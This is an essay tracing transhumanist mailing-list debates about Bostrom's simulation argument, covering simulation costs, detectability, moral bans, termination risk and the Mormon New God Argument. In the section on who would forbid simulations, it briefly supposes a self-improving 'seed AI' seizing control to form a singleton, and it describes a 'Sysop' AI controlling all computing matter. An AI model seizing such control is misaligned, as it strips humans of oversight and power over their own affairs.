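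Corbin, whose 1996 post Finney had revived, thought we are both simulated and original. He accepted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every physically possible history occurs. Any simulation of your life then has an exact counterpart that arose through ordinary physics, and "this world" refers to both, because nothing in your experience distinguishes them. He thought Bostrom's calculations were right at least in spirit, since the other worlds would develop simulations too. On this view, the fraction of simulated copies still matters, but there is no further fact about which copy you are.

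### How much a brain would cost to run

Hanson doubted that many simulations would continue until their inhabitants ran large simulations themselves. Bradbury replied on March 15 that simulators might want to study that very stage to learn how often civilizations survive the singularity, how they fail, or what makes some of them give up dangerous technology. He thought simulators would have enough computing power, because a Matrioshka brain could run all human thought since *Homo erectus* in a few microseconds.

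Hanson granted that some simulations would run to the end and beyond, but said their late stages would take far more computing power than their early ones. Simulators could run many variations on our civilization with the computing power needed for one advanced civilization. However abundant computing becomes, the likelihood that our simulation continues depends on the relative number of simulations of each period. His reply concerns our prospects inside a simulation, and if anything it adds to Bostrom's count of simulated people like us, since early periods take less computing power and can be simulated more often.

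Yudkowsky asked why anyone would simulate in such detail. He guessed that a mind with 5 to 50 times human computing power could understand humanity completely by tracking its larger patterns, using about a thousand interacting "chunks" to understand one person and 20,000 to 100,000 to understand a civilization. Such a mind would learn nothing from running individual lives, and he doubted that a Matrioshka brain would care about the subject anyway. This supports the proposition that almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor-simulations, but only for simulations meant as research. It doesn't apply to simulations run for other purposes, such as letting people attend a party in 1999.

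On March 18 Bradbury gave a much higher estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. He cited an estimate by Gwen Jacobs, from a National Science Foundation meeting, that simulating one second of brain activity would take a month on a petaflops computer, which performs 10^15 operations per second. He converted this to about 3×10^30 operations, but a month has 2.6 million seconds, so the total is only 2.6×10^21. Within the hour Yudkowsky noticed that the figures did not match. That afternoon Bradbury explained that he had mistyped the estimate, and that a month of computing would simulate one *nanosecond* of brain activity. With that correction, his figure of about 10^30 operations per second is right.

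The difference affects what each machine could do. The table compares both versions with Bostrom's highest estimate of a brain's computing power, using 10^21 operations per second for Drexler's sugar-cube computer and 10^42 for the Matrioshka brain.

| | Bostrom's high estimate | Jacobs's estimate as mistyped | Jacobs's estimate as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second of brain activity | 10^17 | 2.6×10^21 | 2.6×10^30 |
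| What one sugar-cube computer can run | 10,000 brains in real time | One brain, 2.6 times too slowly | One brain, 2.6 billion times too slowly |
| Brains a Matrioshka brain can run at once | 10^25 | 4×10^20 | 4×10^11 |
| Time for one ancestor-simulation | 15 microseconds | 0.4 seconds | 13 years |

Bradbury had concluded that the sugar cube would run a brain about a billion times too slowly. Under the mistyped premise, the cube would have run it at close to real time, and a Matrioshka brain could have run a billion times as many brains. With the premise corrected, both of his conclusions stand, apart from a smaller error in the Matrioshka brain's capacity. He wrote that it could run "almost a trillion" brains, or about 126 times the world's population, but his inputs give about 380 billion, or some 60 times the population.

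Bradbury's estimate makes the simulations slower but doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument. At 13 years each, one Matrioshka brain could complete about 77,000 ancestor-simulations in a million years, and a civilization might build many such machines. Bradbury called the estimate "very questionable" and mentioned that an earlier attempt of his had suggested a Matrioshka brain could not simulate even one human brain. If that were right, a single ancestor-simulation would take such a machine more than five trillion years, far longer than the Sun will shine. Bostrom avoids the problem by assuming that a simulation needs to copy a brain only down to its neurons or synapses, so his estimate of the computing power required depends on substrate-independence, as does his claim about consciousness.

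### Would a simulation look simpler?

Curt Adams, who worked with cells in a laboratory, argued that simulations always simplify and so turn out to be simple when examined closely, whereas the real world becomes more complex the closer you look. Yudkowsky replied that a simulator needs to simulate quarks only inside a particle accelerator and cells only under a microscope, and could fake our memories if we caught a mistake.

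Bradbury added that simulators could slow the program down whenever it needed more detail. Including hydrogen atoms in a molecular simulation, for example, forces the computer to use smaller time steps, because the atoms are light and fast. The calculation takes longer, but nothing changes for anyone inside the simulation. Samantha Atkins suggested that the limit of the simulation's detail might look random to its inhabitants rather than simple. Bradbury compared this to a modem, which hisses when it uses the full capacity of a telephone line, and wondered whether quantum randomness might have a similar cause.

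Adams then pointed to radioactive potassium, which decays at a predictable rate. John Clark replied that it does so only when somebody looks, and that he hadn't looked in days. Adams answered that unobserved decays still have effects. By altering mutation rates, they changed the cells he worked with, whether or not the Geiger counter in his lab was switched on. To leave out a decay safely, the simulators would have to know in advance every consequence that anyone might ever notice. If they knew the future that well, they would not need a simulation.

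This objection threatens Bostrom's argument more directly than anything else in the thread. The indifference principle applies only if you have no evidence about whether you are simulated. If simulated people could see the simplifications and we see none, we have such evidence, and can believe we are not simulated even if most people are. Answering the objection therefore requires showing that simulators could hide what they leave out.

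The simulators wouldn't need foreknowledge, because they could use the reruns and memory edits that Bostrom describes to repair each contradiction after it appeared. But they would have to find every contradiction, including one between an old cell culture and a newly repaired Geiger counter, and nobody on the list estimated how much work that would take. Clark asked whether there was any reason to think that our world contains no contradictions. Adams answered that it had appeared remarkably consistent.

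Adams compared the other side to creationists who say that God made the world 6,000 years ago complete with evidence of a much older one. Emlyn O'Regan, who ran an Australian software business, accepted part of the comparison. Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations, justifies setting the simulation hypothesis aside for practical purposes, but doesn't show whether it is true. No measurement could refute the hypothesis either, because we don't know what resources exist outside the simulation. That makes it useless as a theory of cells or potassium. Bostrom's case is still better than the creationist's, because it rests on a count of how many simulated people there would be, and that count can turn out against him.

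Adams also asked why anyone would simulate a huge universe when a galaxy would be more than enough. He argued that beings who simulated a huge universe would not be our descendants, and that humans would be a by-product whose actions gave them no reason to switch the simulation off. Bradbury replied that a simulation can be any size, from a single brain upward. Even so, Hanson's advice assumes simulators who are interested in people, so it would not apply to the ones Adams described.

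### Starting in the middle of a life

In a small simulation like Hanson's party, most people would be adults with decades of memories from before the simulation began. Finney asked where those memories would come from. Simulators could invent realistic pasts only if they could tell how people behave without running a simulation, in which case they wouldn't need the simulation.

Hanson answered that this was a problem only for the first run. After that, simulators would have a library of recordings and could restart from any point with a few changes. Bradbury thought that people would soon connect their brains to the network by optical fiber, which would let later simulators restore them as a database restores an earlier state. For people who lived before that, he thought simulators would have to guess at a past, run it forward repeatedly, and accept the guess if it led to the known present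 99 times out of 100.

Finney then raised the same problem about space. A simulated Los Angeles would need food from somewhere and would have thousands of businesses that deal with the outside world. Filling the gaps with zombies, who act conscious but are not, might not work either, because some would be close friends or relatives of the real people. He proposed surrounding the real people with "partial zombies", conscious actors who know about the simulation and play along, much as in *The Truman Show*.

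Ancestor-simulations largely avoid both problems, since they include everyone and cover all of human history. Finney's questions are relevant to how common short simulations would be, and therefore to Hanson's advice to live for today. Hanson's library would make short simulations easier to produce, but somebody would first have to run a long simulation or record real lives.

### Who would forbid it, and why

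Yudkowsky thought our civilization was heading for either extermination or "Friendliness", his term for a future under benevolent AI, and that neither would allow amoral simulations of whole civilizations. He expected an AI he called the "Sysop" to protect every conscious being's rights by controlling access to all computing matter. Bradbury asked how anyone could enforce this, since an inspector would have to take everything apart atom by atom to be sure it contained no forbidden program. He joked that he would go to a nearby brown dwarf and turn it into a theme park of virtual carnage. Yudkowsky replied that people would own their computers but use them only through the Sysop, so an attempt to violate someone's rights would return an error.

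Bostrom thought it quite possible that we would develop a "singleton", a stable world order with a single power in complete control. People might accept one to prevent somebody from destroying the world with nanobots, or to avoid a wasteful race to colonize space. A superintelligence might also seize control, and Bostrom later gave the example of a self-improving "seed AI". Convergence, however, would require virtually every posthuman civilization to have a singleton that banned ancestor-simulations. Bostrom considered this a real possibility and the one we should hope for.

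Bradbury agreed that advanced civilizations would all approach the limits of physics, but not that they would adopt the same rules. They would start with different stars, planets and supplies of elements, and he saw no reason why some should not allow simulations while others banned them. He could imagine a general rule against simulations if simulating lesser minds always wastes energy. He could also imagine one in favor if simulation is the only thing left to do once a civilization has made the best use of all its matter. He didn't know how to decide between them.

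Yudkowsky's two futures correspond to Bostrom's first two propositions, so his belief that this is the real world is consistent with Bostrom's argument, but only if other civilizations face the same two futures. Bradbury's doubts about convergence are also consistent with the argument. They make it harder to believe that nobody runs ancestor-simulations, so early extinction or stagnation, or life in a simulation, becomes more likely.

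A moral ban also needs a moral reason, and Bradbury denied that virtual suffering was real. Bostrom answered that an injured person knows exactly where the harm is, and that a simulation is itself a physical event in the "basement" universe, the one that contains the computer. Finney argued that if a biological brain in virtual reality is real, so is a computer brain. Bradbury thought a superintelligence would rank us far below cockroaches. Finney replied that this was a separate question, since anyone who disregards simulated beings with a certain level of consciousness should also disregard unsimulated beings with the same level.

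Bradbury then argued that simulated people exist for their creator's purposes, and that the creator may reuse the resources when those purposes end. He compared this to a mother who can feed only one of two infants. Samantha Atkins objected that scarcity excuses such a choice only when it is real and there is no alternative, and that Bradbury was treating conscious beings as property. Corbin proposed slowing an unwanted simulation down instead, running one second of it after a thousand years, another after two thousand more, and so on. Its people would notice nothing and, if the computer lasted forever, would never run out of time. But he also saw nothing wrong with shutting a simulation down, as long as nobody was cruel.

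Bostrom conceded that some posthumans might be so godlike that their well-being counts for enormously more than ours, and that this might justify them in imagining a miserable person in full detail, much as people now justify research on animals. If so, even a civilization with good morals might permit ancestor-simulations, which weakens the argument that posthuman civilizations would converge on not running them for moral reasons.

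Yudkowsky allowed no such exception. He argued that anyone who creates a conscious mind, however weak, has created a citizen, and that historical simulations should use zombies. Bradbury replied that in that case he would program only beings that imitate consciousness without legally having it. If the imitations really felt nothing, a civilization that followed this rule could simulate human history any number of times without adding anyone to Bostrom's count.

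## From the leaked draft to the present: transhumanist responses since July 2001

The March debate had mostly concerned Hanson's advice, but when the Extropians list returned to the subject in July 2001, members discussed Bostrom's draft itself. Brian Atkins, the director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, remarked that Bostrom seemed to have evidence that we live in a simulation. Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, answered that Bostrom had arguments for a higher prior probability, the probability to assign before looking for evidence. He added that nobody had yet found "any actual flaws in the Matrix". Atkins told him to read the new paper and guessed that he would accept its conclusions, since Yudkowsky opposed simulating people without their permission and expected posthumans to oppose it too.

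Chris Hibbert had read the draft without its equations, because it was available only as a Word file and he had extracted the text from the raw data. He found the argument plausible but saw no reason to act on it. It reminded him of a parody of Christian belief, in which an all-powerful being exists but almost never interferes, so nobody can expect any evidence. He granted that Bostrom's statistical reasoning was more convincing than the parody. Bostrom implied that our hosts might switch us off if we developed too much computing power. Hibbert replied that we don't know what limits the hosts face, or which actions would lengthen or shorten the simulation.

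Samantha Atkins answered that we should expect a lack of evidence if we live in a simulation. But we should also expect it if we don't. She thought that stories of an "astral plane" could loosely describe the software and its programmers. She also suggested a new motive for running simulations. After a singularity, some people would still want to live in a pre-singularity world, and a decent civilization could simulate one for them. They would be reborn there, usually without their memories, until they were ready to leave. She noted that some Eastern religions teach almost exactly this.

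Her suggestion weakens the moral case for convergence, because a civilization that bans simulating people without permission could still allow simulations for volunteers. But the number of such lives would depend on how many people wanted to go back and how often, not on the available computing power.

### The finished paper on the list

Bostrom (2001) announced the finished paper on December 1 in *New website*. He wrote that an earlier version had been "leaked" (his quotation marks), and he had posted a link to that version himself in March.

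O'Regan could not see how the paper refuted a transhumanist belief and asked for a simple explanation. Bostrom replied that anyone who doesn't think they live in a simulation must accept one of the other two propositions, so we should hope that we are in a simulation or that convergence is true. He thought the result ruled out many science-fiction futures, including some that Sandberg had invented for role-playing games, but did not rule out the singularity or Yudkowsky's Sysop.

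O'Regan had misread a sentence in which Bostrom called a "naïve transhumanist dogma" false and then, after a colon, stated his own conclusion. O'Regan thought the colon introduced the dogma, so Bostrom seemed to be denying what he had just shown.

O'Regan also noticed that the argument assumes substrate-independence. Bostrom agreed, and said that the assumption was fairly widely supported among philosophers of mind and generally shared by transhumanists. Yudkowsky thought the argument needed only the premise that our own level of reality can be simulated, since we might lack all kinds of properties that unsimulated beings have and never know. But this doesn't remove the assumption. If simulated people had no experiences, anyone who has experiences could infer that they are not simulated, so Yudkowsky's premise has to include the claim that a simulation can produce experiences like ours.

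O'Regan also objected that if simulations within simulations left the outer computer short of computing power, its owners could slow the inner world down, as Corbin had proposed in March for unwanted simulations. Bostrom answered that the simulators might shut the inner world down once it ran too slowly to show them anything interesting.

The science fiction writer Damien Broderick questioned whether simulators would copy a world like this one. He mentioned the physicist Frank Tipler, who expected a computer in the far future to resurrect the dead. He thought such simulators would run improved versions of history, so an exact copy of our world would be very unlikely. Pure experimenters might instead run every possible world, including the most miserable, and Broderick wondered if we lived in one of the most mediocre. Bostrom replied that if Broderick was right, anyone who still believed in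 the simulation hypothesis should mostly believe a narrower version, in which posthumans usually simulate worlds like ours. But if posthumans prefer better worlds, they run few ancestor-simulations, and Broderick's argument supports the second of Bostrom's three propositions.

J. R. Molloy suggested that the argument had left out an option, in which humans evolve alongside posthumans. This scenario conflicts only with the extinction proposition, because the posthumans would still either run ancestor-simulations or not.

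A contributor signing as "G.P." called the argument the best demonstration of a "Christian God" and wanted to extend it from humans to all conscious beings. G.P. also suspected that the mathematics would fail if there were infinitely many beings. It does fail as written, because a fraction of an infinite total is undefined. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom proposes calculating the fraction among people within a sphere and using the value it approaches as the sphere grows.

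Eugene Leitl answered G.P. that an "anthropic effect" makes such probability arguments invalid, and Bostrom asked him to spell out the objection. Leitl had explained to Samantha Atkins that our own existence is a biased sample of one. We were certain to observe ourselves, he argued, so the observation is no evidence of how likely beings like us were to arise. O'Regan pointed out that Bostrom never estimates that likelihood and takes our existence as given. Leitl then admitted, "somewhat sheepishly", that he did not know what was in Bostrom's paper. O'Regan was right about the objection, but he went too far in adding that the paper does not touch on the anthropic principle at all. The paper's indifference principle is a rule about which observer you should expect to be, and Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Anthropic Bias*, was about such rules.

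The thread also continued on SL4, a list for discussing more extreme futures, and by December 7 it had become another argument about the Sysop. Jeff Bone had seen an estimate that accidents would limit the average life to about 600 years even without disease, aging and violence. He doubted that any guardian could foresee every accident, because that would require fine-grained simulation, and physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. Brian Atkins thought a superintelligence could easily simulate the whole planet if it had to. If such forecasts had to include the people, the Sysop would have a reason to run the kind of simulation that Yudkowsky expected it to forbid.

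### Bostrom's own odds

In the same December thread, O'Regan assumed Bostrom thought we were almost certainly simulated. Bostrom replied that he would put the probability at less than 30 percent. Finney thought even a casual "no" was too quick. Hanson had suggested that simulators would choose interesting periods, so Finney took our living in interesting times as slight evidence that we are simulated, but he considered the question wide open.

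Seven months later, Brooks (2002), in the *New Scientist* article *Life's a sim and then you're deleted*, quoted Bostrom as saying that the probability was "close to unity". The two statements are consistent only if the second is conditional. Brooks had already dismissed extinction and lack of interest as improbable, and if neither happens, Bostrom's argument makes a simulation almost certain. Bostrom also called the argument "watertight", which describes its reasoning and doesn't imply that we live in a simulation.

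In the published paper, Bostrom recommended dividing confidence roughly evenly among the three propositions, which gives the simulation hypothesis about one chance in three. BioEdge's *I MIGHT BE A GEEK’S SIMULATION, SAYS TRANSHUMANIST* reported his "gut feeling" of 20 percent. In 2025 he wrote only of a "substantial probability", because a number could suggest false precision. He added that many people who accept the argument find it obvious which proposition is true but disagree about which one, so many of them must be overconfident.

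None of these numbers is derived from the formula, and there is no sign that Bostrom became more convinced of the simulation hypothesis as his argument became famous.

### Living as before

Brooks also asked Bostrom and Hanson how people should live. Hanson repeated his advice from March and recommended telling few people about the simulation, in case everyone began to act unnaturally and the creator lost interest. Bostrom said that anyone who changed their life because of the argument would be "a mad loony", since we have no way of knowing the simulators' purposes. He also saw no danger in talking about it, because a realistic simulation of history would include people with such ideas.

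The Canadian transhumanist George Dvorsky (2004), in *Welcome to the Unreal World*, took Bostrom's side in a column for the web magazine *Betterhumans*. His starting point was a plug-in for the computer game *The Sims* that let the simulated inhabitants play *SimCity*. He used the philosopher Barry Dainton's classification to show how many kinds of simulation there might be:

- In a "hard" simulation, a machine feeds experiences to a real brain; in a "soft" one, the mind itself is software.
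- "Active" inhabitants make their own decisions, while the program determines every experience of "passive" ones.
- Inhabitants may keep their original psychology or receive a new one.
- A "communal" simulation contains many real minds, an "individual" one only one.

We can't tell which kind of simulation we would be in, so Dvorsky advised assuming that other people are real and have their own minds. The advice is sound, because treating a conscious person as a fake does much more harm than treating a fake as a person. But Dvorsky is wrong to criticize Hanson for assuming a faithful reproduction of all human history, because Hanson's advice depends on most simulations being short, partial or staged.

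By 2025 Bostrom had softened his view of Hanson's essay. He thought its considerations might be sound, but that they were weak and others partly outweighed them. His own advice was to brush your teeth, sleep enough, and be kind to people and animals. He made an exception for developing superintelligent machines, where he thought the possibility that we are simulated might matter to how people should build them and what the machines choose to do.

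### Termination as a risk

Bostrom had treated shutdown as a practical danger since 2002, when he included it in a paper on existential risks in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The philosopher Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, reads that paper as ranking shutdown third among the probable causes of human extinction. Greene cited the danger to argue against running ancestor-simulations and against doing experiments to find out whether we live in one.

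The case against running simulations starts from Bostrom's point that the bottom-level computer has to do the computing for all the simulations nested inside it. The simulators' simplest remedy is to end a simulation when its inhabitants start running their own. They could instead change the program, for example so that simulated people never want to build the computers needed, but that would spoil a simulation meant for studying how history might have gone.

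Greene then imagines Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate millions of variations on her own past. Any simulated Margaret who runs the program will be terminated. Greene values running the program at 1 if Margaret is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it at 0. Suppose there are a million simulated Margarets and one original, all reasoning alike. If Margaret decides to run the program, she is almost certainly simulated, so the expected value of running it is very close to −1, and she should not run it.

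That is the calculation under evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about your situation. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of your choice, and some of its defenders find no stable answer here, because the program looks more dangerous the surer Margaret is that she will run it and safer the surer she is that she won't. Greene favors caution. He argues that the same reasoning applies to humanity even if shutdown is far from certain, because scientists would not accept even a 0.001 percent chance of destroying the world in a particle accelerator without extreme benefits.

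If every posthuman civilization reasoned this way, none would run ancestor-simulations, and we would be unsimulated. This route to convergence is attractive because it relies on self-preservation instead of shared morals, but only simulated civilizations are in danger. Greene compares ancestor-simulations to nanobot weapons, which advanced civilizations must learn to control to survive. A civilization that is careless with nanobots dies, whereas an unsimulated civilization that is careless with ancestor-simulations comes to no harm and goes on to create enormous numbers of people like us. If only one posthuman civilization in a thousand were careless, but each of those ran a billion simulations, the average would still be a million per posthuman civilization.

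Greene compares experiments that look for signs of a simulation to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. We would learn almost nothing from a negative result, since simulators could hide the signs. If we did find signs, our history would diverge from any unsimulated one, and simulators who wanted to study unsimulated history might end the program.

Greene thinks philosophical argument carries no such risk, because unsimulated people would engage in it too. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues similarly that simulators have probably wondered about their own reality and can't panic whenever a simulated culture does the same. This point doesn't contradict Greene's argument about experiments.

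Other philosophers reply to that argument that the discovery would barely affect wars, careers or climate policy, so most historical research would still be possible. A faulty experiment might also convince unsimulated people that they are simulated, and simulators could want to know what would follow. The philosophers add that the simulators may well be simulated themselves. If there are three levels of reality, and we are equally likely to be on either of the simulated ones, there is a 50 percent chance that our simulators are simulated too. They might then be especially interested in worlds that make the discovery, and might even shut down worlds that seem unlikely to make it.

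The 50 percent figure comes from counting levels, whereas Bostrom counts people. If simulators usually prevent nesting, most simulated people live directly above the bottom level. But the last possibility is a difficulty for Greene, because it means that refusing to experiment could also be dangerous. A rule against any action with a small chance of destroying us then forbids both experimenting and refusing to experiment. The decision depends on which risk is greater, and nobody knows that.

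Bostrom said in 2025 that we should probably not do an experiment that would give a clear answer, though he doubted that anyone could design one. He was less alarmed about simulations within simulations. Simulators could stop a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, or could end its world without necessarily ending the people in it. Most civilizations would then be simulated but would never run simulations of their own.

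### The New God Argument

O'Regan, an atheist, had told the list in December 2001 that Bostrom's was possibly the best argument for a "god" he had come across. Mormon transhumanists developed the idea into a formal argument. They had a theological reason to be interested, because their tradition teaches that humans can become like God.

Lincoln Cannon, who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006, extended Bostrom's argument to other ways of making worlds. In *Generalized Simulation Argument*, Cannon (2008) wrote that the argument's form remains valid however the worlds are made. That August, in *The New God Argument Begins*, Bradford, West and Cannon (2008) presented the larger argument at the Sunstone symposium in Salt Lake City. *New God Argument Version 3.0* (Cannon, 2014) shows the extension as a separate step, which replaces the word "compute" with "create".

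The latest version, by Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, has three assumptions about our future:

- We will probably become a superhuman civilization before we go extinct.
- That civilization will probably decentralize power.
- It will probably create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history.

Cannon's argument has two further premises, each offering three possibilities. The first is that we will probably go extinct before becoming superhuman, or we will probably not create many worlds like ours, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world. The second is that we will probably go extinct before becoming superhuman, or we will probably centralize power, or superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are. Cannon concludes that a superhuman civilization probably created our world and that such civilizations are probably more compassionate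 than we are. He says this doesn't prove that God exists, only that people who trust in our superhuman potential should also trust in something that may qualify as God.

In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, Marek Wójtowicz (2025) examined an earlier version of the argument and found it valid only if "probably" means more than 50 percent. In a survey he cites, people's interpretations of the word ranged from 45 to 85 percent.

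Even with that definition, the choice about creation doesn't follow from Bostrom's argument. Someone might think there is a 40 percent chance that we will go extinct first, a 29 percent chance that we will survive but create no such worlds, and a 31 percent chance that we will survive and create them, in which case our own world is almost certainly a creation too. This person can accept Bostrom's argument, and agree that we will probably survive and that we will probably create worlds if we do (31 is more than half of 60), yet put the chance that our world is a creation at only 31 percent. Cannon's conclusion requires more than a 50 percent chance that we will both survive and create such worlds.

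In *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator*, Cannon (2025) defends the assumptions about survival and creation partly on practical grounds, saying that active trust in these possibilities makes them more probable because people work to realize them. That may be true of our future, but trust can't change whether somebody created our world in the past.

Brian Eggleston raised a related objection, that our own descendants can't be our creators, so their success matters only if other civilizations came before us. The formula in Cannon's 2025 article therefore has an extra factor for the share of worlds that reached our level earlier. If that factor is one in a thousand, the created share falls from 99 percent to 9 percent.

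Cannon (2025), in *Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation*, tries to restore the high figure with the principle that a feasible and useful technology, once achieved, has probably appeared or will appear elsewhere under similar conditions. He points to eyes, flight, farming and writing, which each arose more than once. However, these examples all come from one planet, so they are weak evidence of how often whole civilizations arise or whether any preceded ours.

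For simulations, Bostrom's indifference principle is enough to answer Eggleston. If one original humanity later runs a million copies of the 21st century, we should expect to be in a copy, even if no other civilization ever existed. But this works only because people inside a copy couldn't tell it from the original. Bostrom notes that people on a planet made habitable by an earlier civilization could work out how old the universe is, and so how many civilizations had had time to make such planets. Cannon therefore needs his principle only for the other kinds of creation he wants to include.

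The claim about compassion has even less support from Bostrom. Cannon argues that a civilization whose members all hold great power must cooperate or destroy itself. But that cooperation doesn't protect simulated people, because they can't hurt their creators. Bostrom's published paper suggested that simulators may be kind because they fear punishment by their own simulators. That fear gives them a reason to behave well only if they expect somebody to reward it.

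Cannon's assumptions about compassion and decentralized power also conflict. Compassionate civilizations might refuse to create a world with as much suffering as ours, which was Bostrom's moral reason why civilizations might converge on not running such simulations. Decentralized power would make that refusal hard to enforce, so some members would probably create worlds anyway. But they would be the members least troubled by the suffering, so our creator would probably be less compassionate than the civilization as a whole.

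Bostrom, who told the list in 2001 that he was a non-religious agnostic, sees no direct logical connection between the simulation hypothesis and an all-powerful, perfectly good God. Simulators would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own world. He mentions philosophers, including Dainton, who use simulators to defend belief in God against the problem of natural evil. They argue that if simulators freely choose to cause earthquakes and diseases, God is not to blame for them. This defense conflicts with Cannon's because it blames the beings whom Cannon wants us to trust.

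Giulio Prisco, who joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, puts resurrection at the center of his response. According to #IAmTranshuman's *Giulio Prisco*, he expects future humans to become godlike, remake the universe and bring back the dead. In *The Cosmic Visions of the Turing Church*, he argues that if a transcendent mind computes our reality, miracles and resurrection make sense within physics. Bostrom's argument allows for this, and Bostrom also considers an afterlife in another simulation a real possibility. But the argument gives no estimate of how many simulators would resurrect anyone, and it supports this hope only if we are simulated, since only then would somebody already have a record of every mind. If we live in the original history, Prisco must rely on future technology to scan the past.
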